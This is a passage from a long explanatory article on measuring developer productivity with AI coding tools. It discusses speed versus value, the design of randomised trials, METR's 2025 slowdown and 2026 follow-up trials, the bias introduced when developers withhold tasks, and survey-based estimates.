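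These differences are small at today's assumed speedup, but they grow quickly as coding gets faster. If coding became 100 times as fast, the uplift in value would be 3.3× with σ at 0.5 and 10× with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, the uplift could never exceed 4×, even if code were written instantly, while with σ at 1 or above it has no upper limit. A small error in estimating σ today could therefore lead to a large error in a forecast for a few years from now.

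### Cadillac tasks

Developers also write code for purposes they would never have bothered with before. The discussion so far leaves this out, because it treats code as a single product that developers make more of. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham explains the term with an example in which the price of a Cadillac falls to that of a Toyota, while the Toyota's price stays the same. Someone who always bought Toyotas can now have a nicer car, but she has not saved the Cadillac's old price, because she would never have paid it.

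METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive data dashboard that the project hardly needs. Suppose the developer gives up half an hour of coding for a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. Without AI, her day would now have taken 28 hours, with 14 for other coding, ten for the dashboard and four for meetings. This raises her uplift on new tasks from 2.5× to 3.5×. If the dashboard is worth no more than the code she gave up for it, her uplift in value is still 2×.

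*Formal Uplift* describes a similar experience that one of its two authors had with apps for his own use. Earlier AI tools had made them easier to build, but he began only when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Something that would have taken him months now took minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that his productivity had not risen massively, because he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were worth little compared with the effort. A constant σ describes such cases badly, because demand stays near zero until the time needed falls below some point and then jumps.

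Work that people would not have done without AI seems to be common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. One METR staff member would have skipped 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the hours that all eight would have taken by hand. Estimates based on transcripts, such as Anthropic's finding that AI cuts task time by 80%, include these jobs at the full time they would have taken by hand.

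METR surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value in early 2026 and found the expected gap between the two. The median respondent reported a 3× gain in speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4× to 2×. METR had expected a larger difference. These figures are respondents' own guesses, so the gap is better evidence of how they understand speed and value than of the true size of either gain.

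Still, work that people would not have done by hand can be valuable. For example, a set of tests might take 40 hours to write by hand and save 30 hours of repairs. Writing them by hand would take more time than it saved, but if AI cuts the writing to two hours, the tests are an excellent use of time. Counting them as 40 hours saved overstates their value by a third, which is a much smaller error than counting an unneeded dashboard as ten hours of useful work.

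Some of the extra work at Anthropic looks more like the tests. Employees mentioned documentation, testing and small tools that speed up other tasks. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", minor irritations, such as badly organised code, that people usually put off fixing. Anthropic says these fixes "could add up to larger productivity and efficiency gains", which is plausible but not a measurement. Other employees used Claude for work they had lacked the skill to do, rather than the time. One engineer who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see used it to build a complex user interface that he said he could not have made himself. Multiplying hours can miss the value of such work altogether.

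Kwa suggests a way to estimate the minimum value of a job done with AI. If AI makes the job 25 times as fast, an hour of manual work now takes 2.4 minutes. Someone who sensibly chooses to spend those minutes on the job must expect it to be at least as valuable as 2.4 minutes of her other work, so the job is worth at least 4% of the hours it would take by hand. This minimum doesn't hold if people do the job because building things with AI is fun.

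It therefore makes sense to count this work, but at less than the full time it would have taken by hand. A manager could ask the developer how long she would have been willing to spend on each job by hand, and count only that. Cunningham also suggests adding an artificial delay, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which tasks people abandon. If the developer gives up the dashboard to avoid a five-minute delay, she did not value it at ten hours of work.

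### Matching the measure to the decision

An employer who wants to know how many developers the existing workload requires should use uplift on old tasks. If that uplift is 1.6×, work that used to occupy ten developers needs 6.25, so seven would be enough. An employer who divided by 2.5 instead would keep only four, and they could do just 64% of the work. An employer who plans to keep all ten and wants to know how much more they will achieve should use uplift in value.

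A company deciding whether to buy a tool also needs to know the uplift in value, but it can often start with the time saved on old tasks, which gives a cautious minimum. If the three hours saved on the developer's old workload already cover the tool's price, the company doesn't need to work out what her dashboards are worth. METR tried to measure value directly by asking workers how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking the tools away from some participants.

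Forecasts of AI progress also need uplift in value, with value defined as research progress. In the example, a forecaster who tracked old tasks would never see a gain above 2×, however good the tools became, and one who tracked new tasks would count every quickly built dashboard as research. METR recommends asking how many months it would have taken to deliver *equally valuable* work without AI, and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people using the tools. The answers would describe the contribution of individual researchers, whose work is only one factor in how fast AI improves.

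## Timing developers in a randomised trial

A randomised trial usually times tasks fixed in advance, so its result comes closest to uplift on old tasks. How far one can trust the result depends on a few design decisions, which differed greatly across three well-known trials. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had freelancers write a small web server with or without GitHub Copilot. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed*, gave Google engineers a task in the company's own code. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues timed open-source developers on issues from their own projects.

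### Set tasks or the developers' own

When every developer does the same set task, researchers can compare their times directly and decide beforehand what counts as a correct solution. But people who have never seen the code must be able to finish the task in one sitting, so it is usually short, self-contained and clearly described, which may suit AI unusually well. Becker and colleagues object that writing a simple web server is unlike most software work and that the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

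Paradis and colleagues tried to make their assigned task more realistic. Their engineers started from ten files and 474 lines of existing code, searched Google's code base, and updated the build and test files. But the task had to fit into about three hours, and it had a definite solution, which real work often lacks.

Developers' own tasks involve things that set tasks leave out, such as old code, demanding reviewers and unwritten knowledge. They also range from a few minutes to many hours, which makes the results noisier, and the average result applies only to the kind of project the tasks came from.

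The choice of measure seems to matter a great deal. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 studies of productivity published up to 2025. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the gap between the groups is half the typical spread within them. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the true effect in the last two settings could easily be zero. Part of this difference may come from how productivity was measured, since the laboratory studies timed tasks while most of the field studies counted commits or lines of code.

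### Randomising people or tasks

Peng and colleagues and Paradis and colleagues randomised developers rather than tasks. They had to, because each study set a single task, and nobody can do the same task twice without remembering the solution. The drawback is that developers differ so much in how long they take. At Google, engineers spent between four minutes and four and a half hours on the same task, although three of the 96 did not finish.

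This spread limits how small an effect a trial can detect. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. For two groups of *n* people each, it is

standard error = spread × √(2 ÷ n)

Paradis and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, so that a percentage difference between groups could be measured by subtraction. The standard deviation on that scale was 0.69, so with 48 people per group the standard error of the difference was 0.14. The 95% interval excludes zero only if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, which here means a saving of at least 24%. For an estimated saving of 10% to be enough, Google would have needed about 660 engineers in total.

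In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without the AI tool, so researchers can learn more from each person by comparing her own results under the two conditions. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), every participant did one programming task with Copilot and a different one without any AI. The researchers randomised which task came first and which one was done with Copilot, so neither a harder task nor tiredness should favour either condition.

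METR's trial randomly assigns each task on a developer's list to be done with or without AI, so a fast developer contributes fast times to both groups. But work done with AI can affect later work done without it. If an agent writes a module on Monday and the developer has to change it by hand on Tuesday, she may be slower because she never learned how it works. A company that wants to know how a tool changes work over several months should therefore randomise people, or whole teams, even though it will need many more of them.

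### When a task begins and ends

A developer who knows she can use AI might plan a bigger job. "Improve the error messages" could mean rewriting three messages by hand or all forty with an agent. The developers in METR's trial therefore described each issue and estimated its completion time before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Trials that count pull requests lack this safeguard.

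Researchers also have to define when the task is finished. Peng and colleagues stopped the clock when the code first passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could read. This rule is unambiguous, but developers can write code that passes the tests and does little else well. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how ten experienced developers work with a coding agent, participants could run the tests at any time but could not read them.

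METR used a stricter measure, in which developers counted all the time they needed to get the code ready to merge, including any changes a reviewer asked for. This takes quality into account, but it depends on reviewers, who don't always respond in time. When the study ended, 27 issues had still not been reviewed, and the researchers had to fill in the average review-related time for each group.

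Some participants never finish the task. In the web server trial, 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it finished, and the average times leave out the rest. If a tool helps weaker developers finish a task they would otherwise have given up on, their slow times raise its average and make the tool look worse. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the same amount of time and scoring how much of the task they get right.

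### Who keeps the time

Peng and colleagues measured the time from the creation of a participant's copy of the project to the first version that passed every test, including any lunch break. Four participants, all working without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, and the records do not show how much of that time they spent working. The result held up when the researchers excluded them. Paradis and colleagues timed engineers using logs from Google's editor and related tools, which do not record time engineers spend thinking away from the screen.

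METR's developers timed themselves and counted only active work, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week was recorded as two and a half hours. They usually recorded their screens as well, so the researchers could check the reported times against the recordings.

The difference between total time and the developer's active time matters more with agents. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, and she spends another ten minutes instructing it and checking the result. The total time is 50 minutes, but her active time is only ten. Her employer may care more about the ten minutes, while a customer waiting for the fix may care more about the 50. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) compares total time with Copilot to active time with an agent, which is a reasonable way to measure effort but doesn't show which tool finished sooner. A developer who runs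 several agents at once also has to decide which task each minute belongs to, which makes her own time records less reliable.

How developers are paid can also affect their times. Peng and colleagues paid $160 for finishing within half an hour, and the payment fell in steps to $20 after two and a half hours. METR paid $150 an hour, because bonuses for finished issues might have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. An hourly rate gives developers no reason to hurry, but this is equally true with and without AI.

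### Allowing for difficulty

Random assignment rarely divides the hard tasks evenly between the groups with and without AI. Researchers can correct for this using anything that predicts how long a task will take, provided they recorded it before the assignment. If researchers asked about difficulty afterwards, developers might rate a task as easy because AI had made it easy, and the correction would remove part of the effect being measured. METR used developers' forecasts of how long each issue would take without AI. Paradis and colleagues had only one task, so they adjusted for differences between engineers, such as seniority and daily hours of coding.

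### The early set-task trials

Peng and colleagues ran their trial in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. They recruited 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork, who typically had about six years of experience. The average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. The researchers describe this as "55.8% faster", but 55.8% is the reduction in time, which corresponds to a speedup of about 2.3×. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of between 1.3× and 9×. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

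Google ran its trial in the summer of 2024. Half of the 96 engineers could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. They took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the other half took. The researchers' best estimate is a reduction of about 21%, after adjusting for seniority, coding hours and how often the engineers already used AI.

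The interval around that 21% runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it narrowly includes no effect. A simpler comparison without the adjustments was statistically significant, and adjusting instead for familiarity with the task gave 26%. Google's tools probably saved time on this task, but the trial doesn't establish whether they saved a little or a lot. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own team's tools and caution against assuming the figure applies to other tools or later dates.

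Other studies from this period also found savings. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, describe an experiment at ANZ Bank in which developers completed Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot. In their own late-2024 study, people who used AI to add a feature to a web application had a median time 30.7% lower than people who did the task without it. They treat this comparison as observational, so the saving may partly reflect differences between the two groups. All of these results predate the wide use of agents.

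### Set tasks with agents

Researchers have since tested agents on set tasks, but mostly against other AI tools. In *Code with Me or for Me*, 20 experienced Copilot users tried both Copilot and OpenHands, an agent. According to *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity*, a summary of the study, the participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Among those who succeeded, the agent roughly halved the effort.

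In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. They included no group without AI because participants in such groups often use ChatGPT anyway.

Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their programs with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did not do much better than the rest, although they started from more complete programs. Some of the time an agent saves may therefore be lost to extra work later, after most trials have stopped measuring.

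A 2026 trial at Anthropic included a group without AI, but the tool it tested was a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Participants worked with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. PPC Land reports that those with the assistant took 23 minutes on average and those without it took 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The assistant could write complete solutions, but some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

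None of these trials measures how much time a current agent saves compared with working by hand. METR's trial comes closest, but the agents it used are now old.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues looked for developers who knew their projects extremely well. Fifty-one expressed interest, and 16 contributed to the results. On average, these 16 had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. They averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old.

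The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average. Based on the coin flips, they could use AI on 136 of the issues but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, and METR gave them Cursor subscriptions and a short training session. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for coding at the time.

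METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and paid them more for accurate answers. Both groups and the developers expected AI to save a lot of time.

| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the coin flips | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
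| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

On these averages, an issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developer believed afterwards that it had taken 80. Many hours of using the tools had barely changed the developers' minds.

Issues that the developers expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. On the issues where they forecast savings of a third or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown was greatest where they expected the least help. But they were much too optimistic about how much time AI would save overall.

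Developers can also underestimate how much AI tools help. Participants in the web server trial guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, but those who had it finished in less than half the time taken by those who didn't. Subtracting a fixed amount from developers' estimates therefore will not correct them.

### Why 34% became 19%

METR estimated the effect with a regression, which finds the numbers α, β and δ that best fit this equation:

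log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

*AI* is 1 for issues on which the developer could use AI and 0 for the others. *Forecast* is the time she expected to need without AI. The number δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and β is the effect of allowing AI once the forecast is taken into account. Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares times by proportion, so half an hour extra on a one-hour issue counts as much as two hours extra on a four-hour issue. To turn β back into a percentage, one calculates

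change in time = e^β − 1

A β of about 0.174 gives 1.19 − 1, or 19% more time.

Without any adjustment, the average issue with AI took 34% longer than the average issue without it. But the coin flips had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, which developers had expected to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. Those issues would have taken longer anyway, so a rough correction is to divide 1.34 by 116 ÷ 106, which gives 1.22, or 22% more time. This correction accounts for most of the difference between 34% and 19%. Much of the remainder probably comes from the logarithms, which give a few very long issues less influence than they have in an ordinary average.

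The imbalance in difficulty was small enough to be due to chance, but correcting for it still makes sense. Developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI, so the correction cannot remove any of AI's effect. Becker and colleagues also tried several other formulas and found a slowdown with every one.

### Where the time went

To see what developers did differently, METR's staff and hired labellers went through 143 hours of screen recordings and timed each activity to within about ten seconds. After removing recordings with technical faults, cheating or times that did not match the developers' reports, they had 74 issues and 84 hours of video left.

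When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for the AI and reviewed its work, and they were idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Since the issues took longer overall, the added work and waiting must have taken more time than AI saved on coding and searching. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so the percentages may not hold for longer issues.

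Much of the AI's work was wasted. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code himself.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

The researchers had not expected a slowdown, so they examined 21 possible reasons for it.

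| Evidence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Supports the explanation (5) | Developers expected too much of AI; they knew their projects very well; the projects were large and complex; the AI's output was unreliable; the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects |
| Unclear (10) | The trial encouraged overuse of AI; the issues were not typical; AI led developers to do more than an issue required; they chose the order of their issues; heavy AI users stayed away; developers preferred easier work to faster work; their first drafts were worse with AI; they used AI less skilfully than most people; the AI was slow to respond; better prompting or more computing power would have helped |
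| Contradicts the explanation (6) | Cursor was unfamiliar; developers cheated or did not use AI; they left issues unfinished; the measure of time was misleading; the statistical method was misleading; the models were out of date |

The five supported explanations fit together. A developer who has worked on a project for years knows where a change belongs and which odd cases it must handle. She may need longer to explain this to the AI and correct its mistakes than to write the code herself. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. In the second half of the trial, when METR collected familiarity ratings, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of issues they knew best.

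The developers kept using AI tools because they were overconfident about how much the tools helped. If they had known that the tools were slowing them down, they could have stopped using them and worked at about their usual speed.

Still, Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. They had too few issues to compare many subgroups reliably, and anyone who tests 21 explanations should expect one or two to look convincing by chance.

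### How well the result holds up

The trial had only 16 developers, but METR estimates that AI slowed down about three-quarters of them, so the result does not come from one or two people. The confidence interval for the slowdown stays about the same after allowing for similarities between issues from the same developer, and becomes somewhat wider after also treating the 16 as a random sample of a larger population. They were not a random sample, so no calculation can show how well the result applies to developers in general.

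Inexperience with Cursor does not appear to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but AI slowed those developers down by about as much as the rest. Leaving out each developer's first few issues with AI, up to the first eight, also made little difference.

Much longer experience might still help. The only developer whom METR recorded as having more than 50 hours with Cursor worked faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having used it for more than 100 hours before the trial, and AI had slowed this person down. The effect across both developers is roughly zero, but two people are too few to settle the question.

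The developers reported their own hours for each issue. That is easier than estimating how long the same work would have taken without AI, so their poor estimates of AI's effect don't necessarily make the reported hours unreliable. On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures. METR also tested whether the missing reviews could explain the result. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even when METR assumed an hour of additional work after review for one group and none for the other.

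Several other possible flaws seem minor. The labellers found forbidden use of AI in three of 54 recordings. Developers who finished every issue they had committed to were 21% slower with AI. Some developers used a different editor for the issues without AI, but those who used similar editors throughout were 24% slower with AI.

All of METR's developers were experts on mature code, so the trial is good evidence about experts working on code they know, but it could not test whether the slowdown extends to other work, such as a start-up building its first product. Becker and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they think AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or in code the developer has never seen. One participant who was using a Git feature for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours.

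The 19% slowdown was also measured with early-2025 tools. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 Opus came out. METR had preliminary evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but typically left out important tests or documentation. Later models are far better at finishing such work, so the 19% is not a good estimate of the effect of the tools developers use now. The estimates from METR's second trial already pointed towards a saving.

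Better tools also make this kind of trial harder to run. After the first trial, one of the 16 developers told METR they would probably not join another, because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work.

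## When developers will not work without AI

Ten of the 16 developers from the first trial joined METR's second, which began in August 2025, along with 47 new recruits. The procedure was much the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026, along with their reasons for distrusting them. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

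Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed people citing the trial as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten developers, and its interval includes a slowdown. The trial also does not confirm the slowdown of early 2025, since both estimates point towards a saving. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants. It calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

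### The people and tasks that stayed out

Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One developer from the first trial was torn, wanting to help the research but saying "I really like using AI!" If the people who expect most from AI also gain most from it, their absence makes the measured time saving too small.

Developers who did take part could still leave tasks out of the study. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks also makes the time saving look smaller, and the effect can be large even if few tasks are missing.

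Suppose a developer has five tasks. Four take ten hours each by hand and nine and a half with AI. The fifth is like the tasks this developer avoided.

| Tasks | Time by hand | Time with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary tasks | 40 h | 38 h | −5% |
| The task AI helps most | 20 h | 2 h | −90% |
| All five | 60 h | 40 h | −33% |

If she submits only the four ordinary tasks, the trial will measure a saving of about 5%, even though AI saves her a third of her time overall. Random assignment cannot prevent this, because the tasks are randomized after she has chosen which ones to submit. Adding a thousand more tasks chosen in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%.

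METR asked how many developers held tasks back but did not report how much work those tasks involved, which could greatly change the estimated saving. Suppose 40% of the new recruits each withheld a fifth of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI would have cut the time for that work by 90%. The missing tasks would then be 8% of all the work, and the 4% saving would become 11%. If every recruit had withheld a fifth, the saving would become 21%.

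The pay cut probably made both problems worse. METR attributes them mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, but the tools improved and the pay fell between the same two trials, so the data don't show how much each change contributed.

### Problems after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest of these tasks, the ones they finished make working without AI look faster than it is, so the trial again understates the time AI saves.

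Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. This could make the estimated time saving too low if developers using AI spent time on tests they would otherwise skip, or too high if they accepted sloppier code from the AI.

Agents had also changed which tasks some developers attempted. In a later note, METR suggests that the tasks in both its trials were probably somewhere between those people would choose without AI and those they would choose with it. The results therefore do not cleanly measure uplift on either set of tasks.

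METR concludes that its estimates of time saved are probably a lower bound. The two clearest problems, missing developers and missing tasks, do tend to make the estimates too low, but differences in quality and the difficulty of recording time could have the opposite effect.

### Timing work when several agents run at once

A developer who hands an issue to an agent often works on something else while she waits. Participants who worked this way found it hard to say how long an issue had taken.

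Suppose a developer runs three agents on three issues for an hour, switching between them. If she records an hour for each issue, the total is three hours instead of one, and AI looks three times as slow as it was. If she records 20 minutes for each, the total is right, but the individual times are guesses. The trial can also overstate the time AI saves. If she does a no-AI task while an agent works on another issue, the agent's questions may interrupt her and make the no-AI task take longer.

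METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed a message to an agent. To avoid counting the same time twice, it counts a window only once, however many agents were running. This gives a reasonable total for the day, but it would miss half an hour spent reading an agent's code without sending a message, and it does not show how long any one issue took.

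Trials that have developers complete issues one at a time may also miss part of the benefit. Of the seven METR employees in that analysis, the one with the largest estimated time savings had an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. Still, METR thinks its one-at-a-time trials may have understated the possible gain, and it recommends that future trials let developers work on several issues at once or give them larger issues that several agents can share.

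### Looking for the missing gain in the remaining data

The blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to check whether AI helped some tasks and developers much more than others. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates that AI cut completion time by 6% across the whole sample. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who benefited most, it was about 25%.

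TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were absent and that these resembled those in the sample that AI helped most. This raised the estimated overall time saving to about 20%.

None of these estimates has a confidence interval, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. Assuming that half the tasks are missing also goes further than METR's survey implies, since the 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks. But 20% isn't an upper limit. If AI cuts a job from 20 hours to two, it saves 90% of the time, far more than TFD estimated for any developer who took part, and developers admitted to leaving out such jobs. TFD acknowledges that no adjustment of this kind can truly correct for them.

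### Does refusing to work without AI show that it saves time?

A developer who refuses to give up AI presumably believes that it helps her, but the first trial showed how wrong such beliefs can be. She may also value something other than speed. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. An Uber is less tiring than walking as well as faster, so people might well take one even if traffic moved at walking pace. At BNY Mellon, hundreds of developers were very satisfied with Copilot even though they thought it saved them half an hour a week at most.

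METR's trial paid developers $50 an hour, so a task that took 20 hours by hand earned $1,000, while the same task done in two hours with AI earned $100. Developers who withheld such tasks gave up a chance at the larger sum. They may have found the work unbearably tedious without AI, or they may have had better uses for the extra 18 hours than earning $50 an hour. Raising the pay would help distinguish these reasons, because a developer who still refuses at a rate well above what she could earn elsewhere is probably not worried about the lost time.

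METR has also suggested asking people, for comparison, how much they would have to be paid to give up other work tools. If developers demanded nearly as much to give up a favourite editor as to give up AI, their attachment to AI would be weak evidence that it makes them faster.

People may also refuse because they are out of practice. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than they were a few years ago. Its hypothetical example is a task that took someone eight hours in 2024 and would take 20 today without AI. If the task takes four hours with AI, the saving is 80% compared with working by hand today, but 50% compared with 2024. The essay offers no measurements of this loss of skill. If the loss is real, trials that compare work with and without AI will increasingly overstate how much faster people have become since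 they got the tools. The trials would still correctly measure how much time an employer would lose by taking the tools away.

Developers' refusal to work without AI is good evidence that they want it, but only weak evidence of how much time it saves them. It also shows that the developers who remain in a trial are not typical.

### Six other designs

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each avoids some of the second trial's problems but has a cost.

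| Design | What it would improve | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold tasks back | Higher pay per hour; too short for long projects |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so selection effects return |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about value as well as time | People have to guess how they would have done without AI |
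| Set tasks | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The tasks may be unlike real work |
| Capability tests of agents working alone | No need to measure people using AI | Does not show how much time a person saves |
| Randomising people instead of tasks | Developers cannot choose tasks to suit a coin flip | More refusals, since some people must give up AI entirely; needs many more participants |

METR published one observational study, the analysis of its own employees' transcripts, a week before this list. It has since published its survey of 349 technical workers, which was still subject to selection effects because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

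METR also ran a pilot with a fixed task, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

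This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Everyone gets a capable AI model, so developers have less reason to refuse. They can't withhold a task, and because the researchers score how fast the program runs, an attempt counts even if more improvement was possible. The researchers count only the person's own working time. But the pilot covers one task, chosen because progress on it is easy to measure, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

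*Cyborg evals* recommends the same kind of comparison for each new generation of models. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong essay, proposes timing people on 50 tasks with the latest AI and comparing the results with estimates of how long the tasks would take without it. If the tasks average an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

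Observational studies can sometimes use an event that forces developers to change tools. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had been using Fable 5, most of whom switched to Opus 4.8, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

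That may not conflict with METR's 1.8×, because merges are a poor measure of time saved. The Fable 5 users were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before the model came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, so few of these merges show that anyone else judged the work good enough. A developer could also have finished the same pull request in half the time without changing the merge rate. The two studies also used different older models for comparison. More surprisingly, Fable 5 appeared in 82% of these developers' pull requests during its first three days but in only 27% during the two weeks after access returned, so many who had tried it did not go back to it right away.

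In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used a broader observational design, comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They found that coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output.

METR has also continued to test what AI models can do. Most recently, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on public models. Such tests often measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it without AI. Researchers therefore still have to find people willing to work without AI, and if those people had lost some of their skill, the tasks would appear longer than they once did.

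The remaining options are shorter trials with and without AI, and trials that assign some people to work without it throughout. METR's list of research, which runs to July 2026, includes no new trial of either kind. People will still work by hand for a short time, as they did for about 25 minutes in Anthropic's trial with the Trio library. Having them do longer tasks by hand gets more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the hours it would have saved.

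## Estimating time saved without a control group

Companies that can't afford to have some people work without AI for comparison can use two cheaper methods. They can ask people how much time AI saves them, or they can look at what people did with AI and estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Both methods rely on a guess about the time without AI.

### Four true answers about one week

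The developer in the earlier example splits an eight-hour day between coding and meetings, and now codes four times as fast. She could truthfully give any of these answers about the same five-day week.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many hours does AI save you on the work you used to do? | 15 |
| How many more hours would this week's work have taken without AI? | 60 |
| How many times as fast do you do your current work? | 2.5× |
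| How many weeks would you have needed without AI to produce something as valuable? | 2 |

The first two answers both count hours saved, but they differ by a factor of four. Her old week's work now takes 25 hours instead of 40, a saving of 15 hours. This week's work, with all the extra code, took 40 hours and would have taken 100 without AI, a saving of 60.

METR put several such questions to the same people in the survey that produced medians of 3× for speed and 1.4× to 2× for value. It ran from February to April 2026, and the 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The three questions about value asked:

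- how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

METR intended the first and last questions to give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say she would have produced half the value in one month, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to give higher numbers, because several people lose time coordinating, but found no clear sign that it did.

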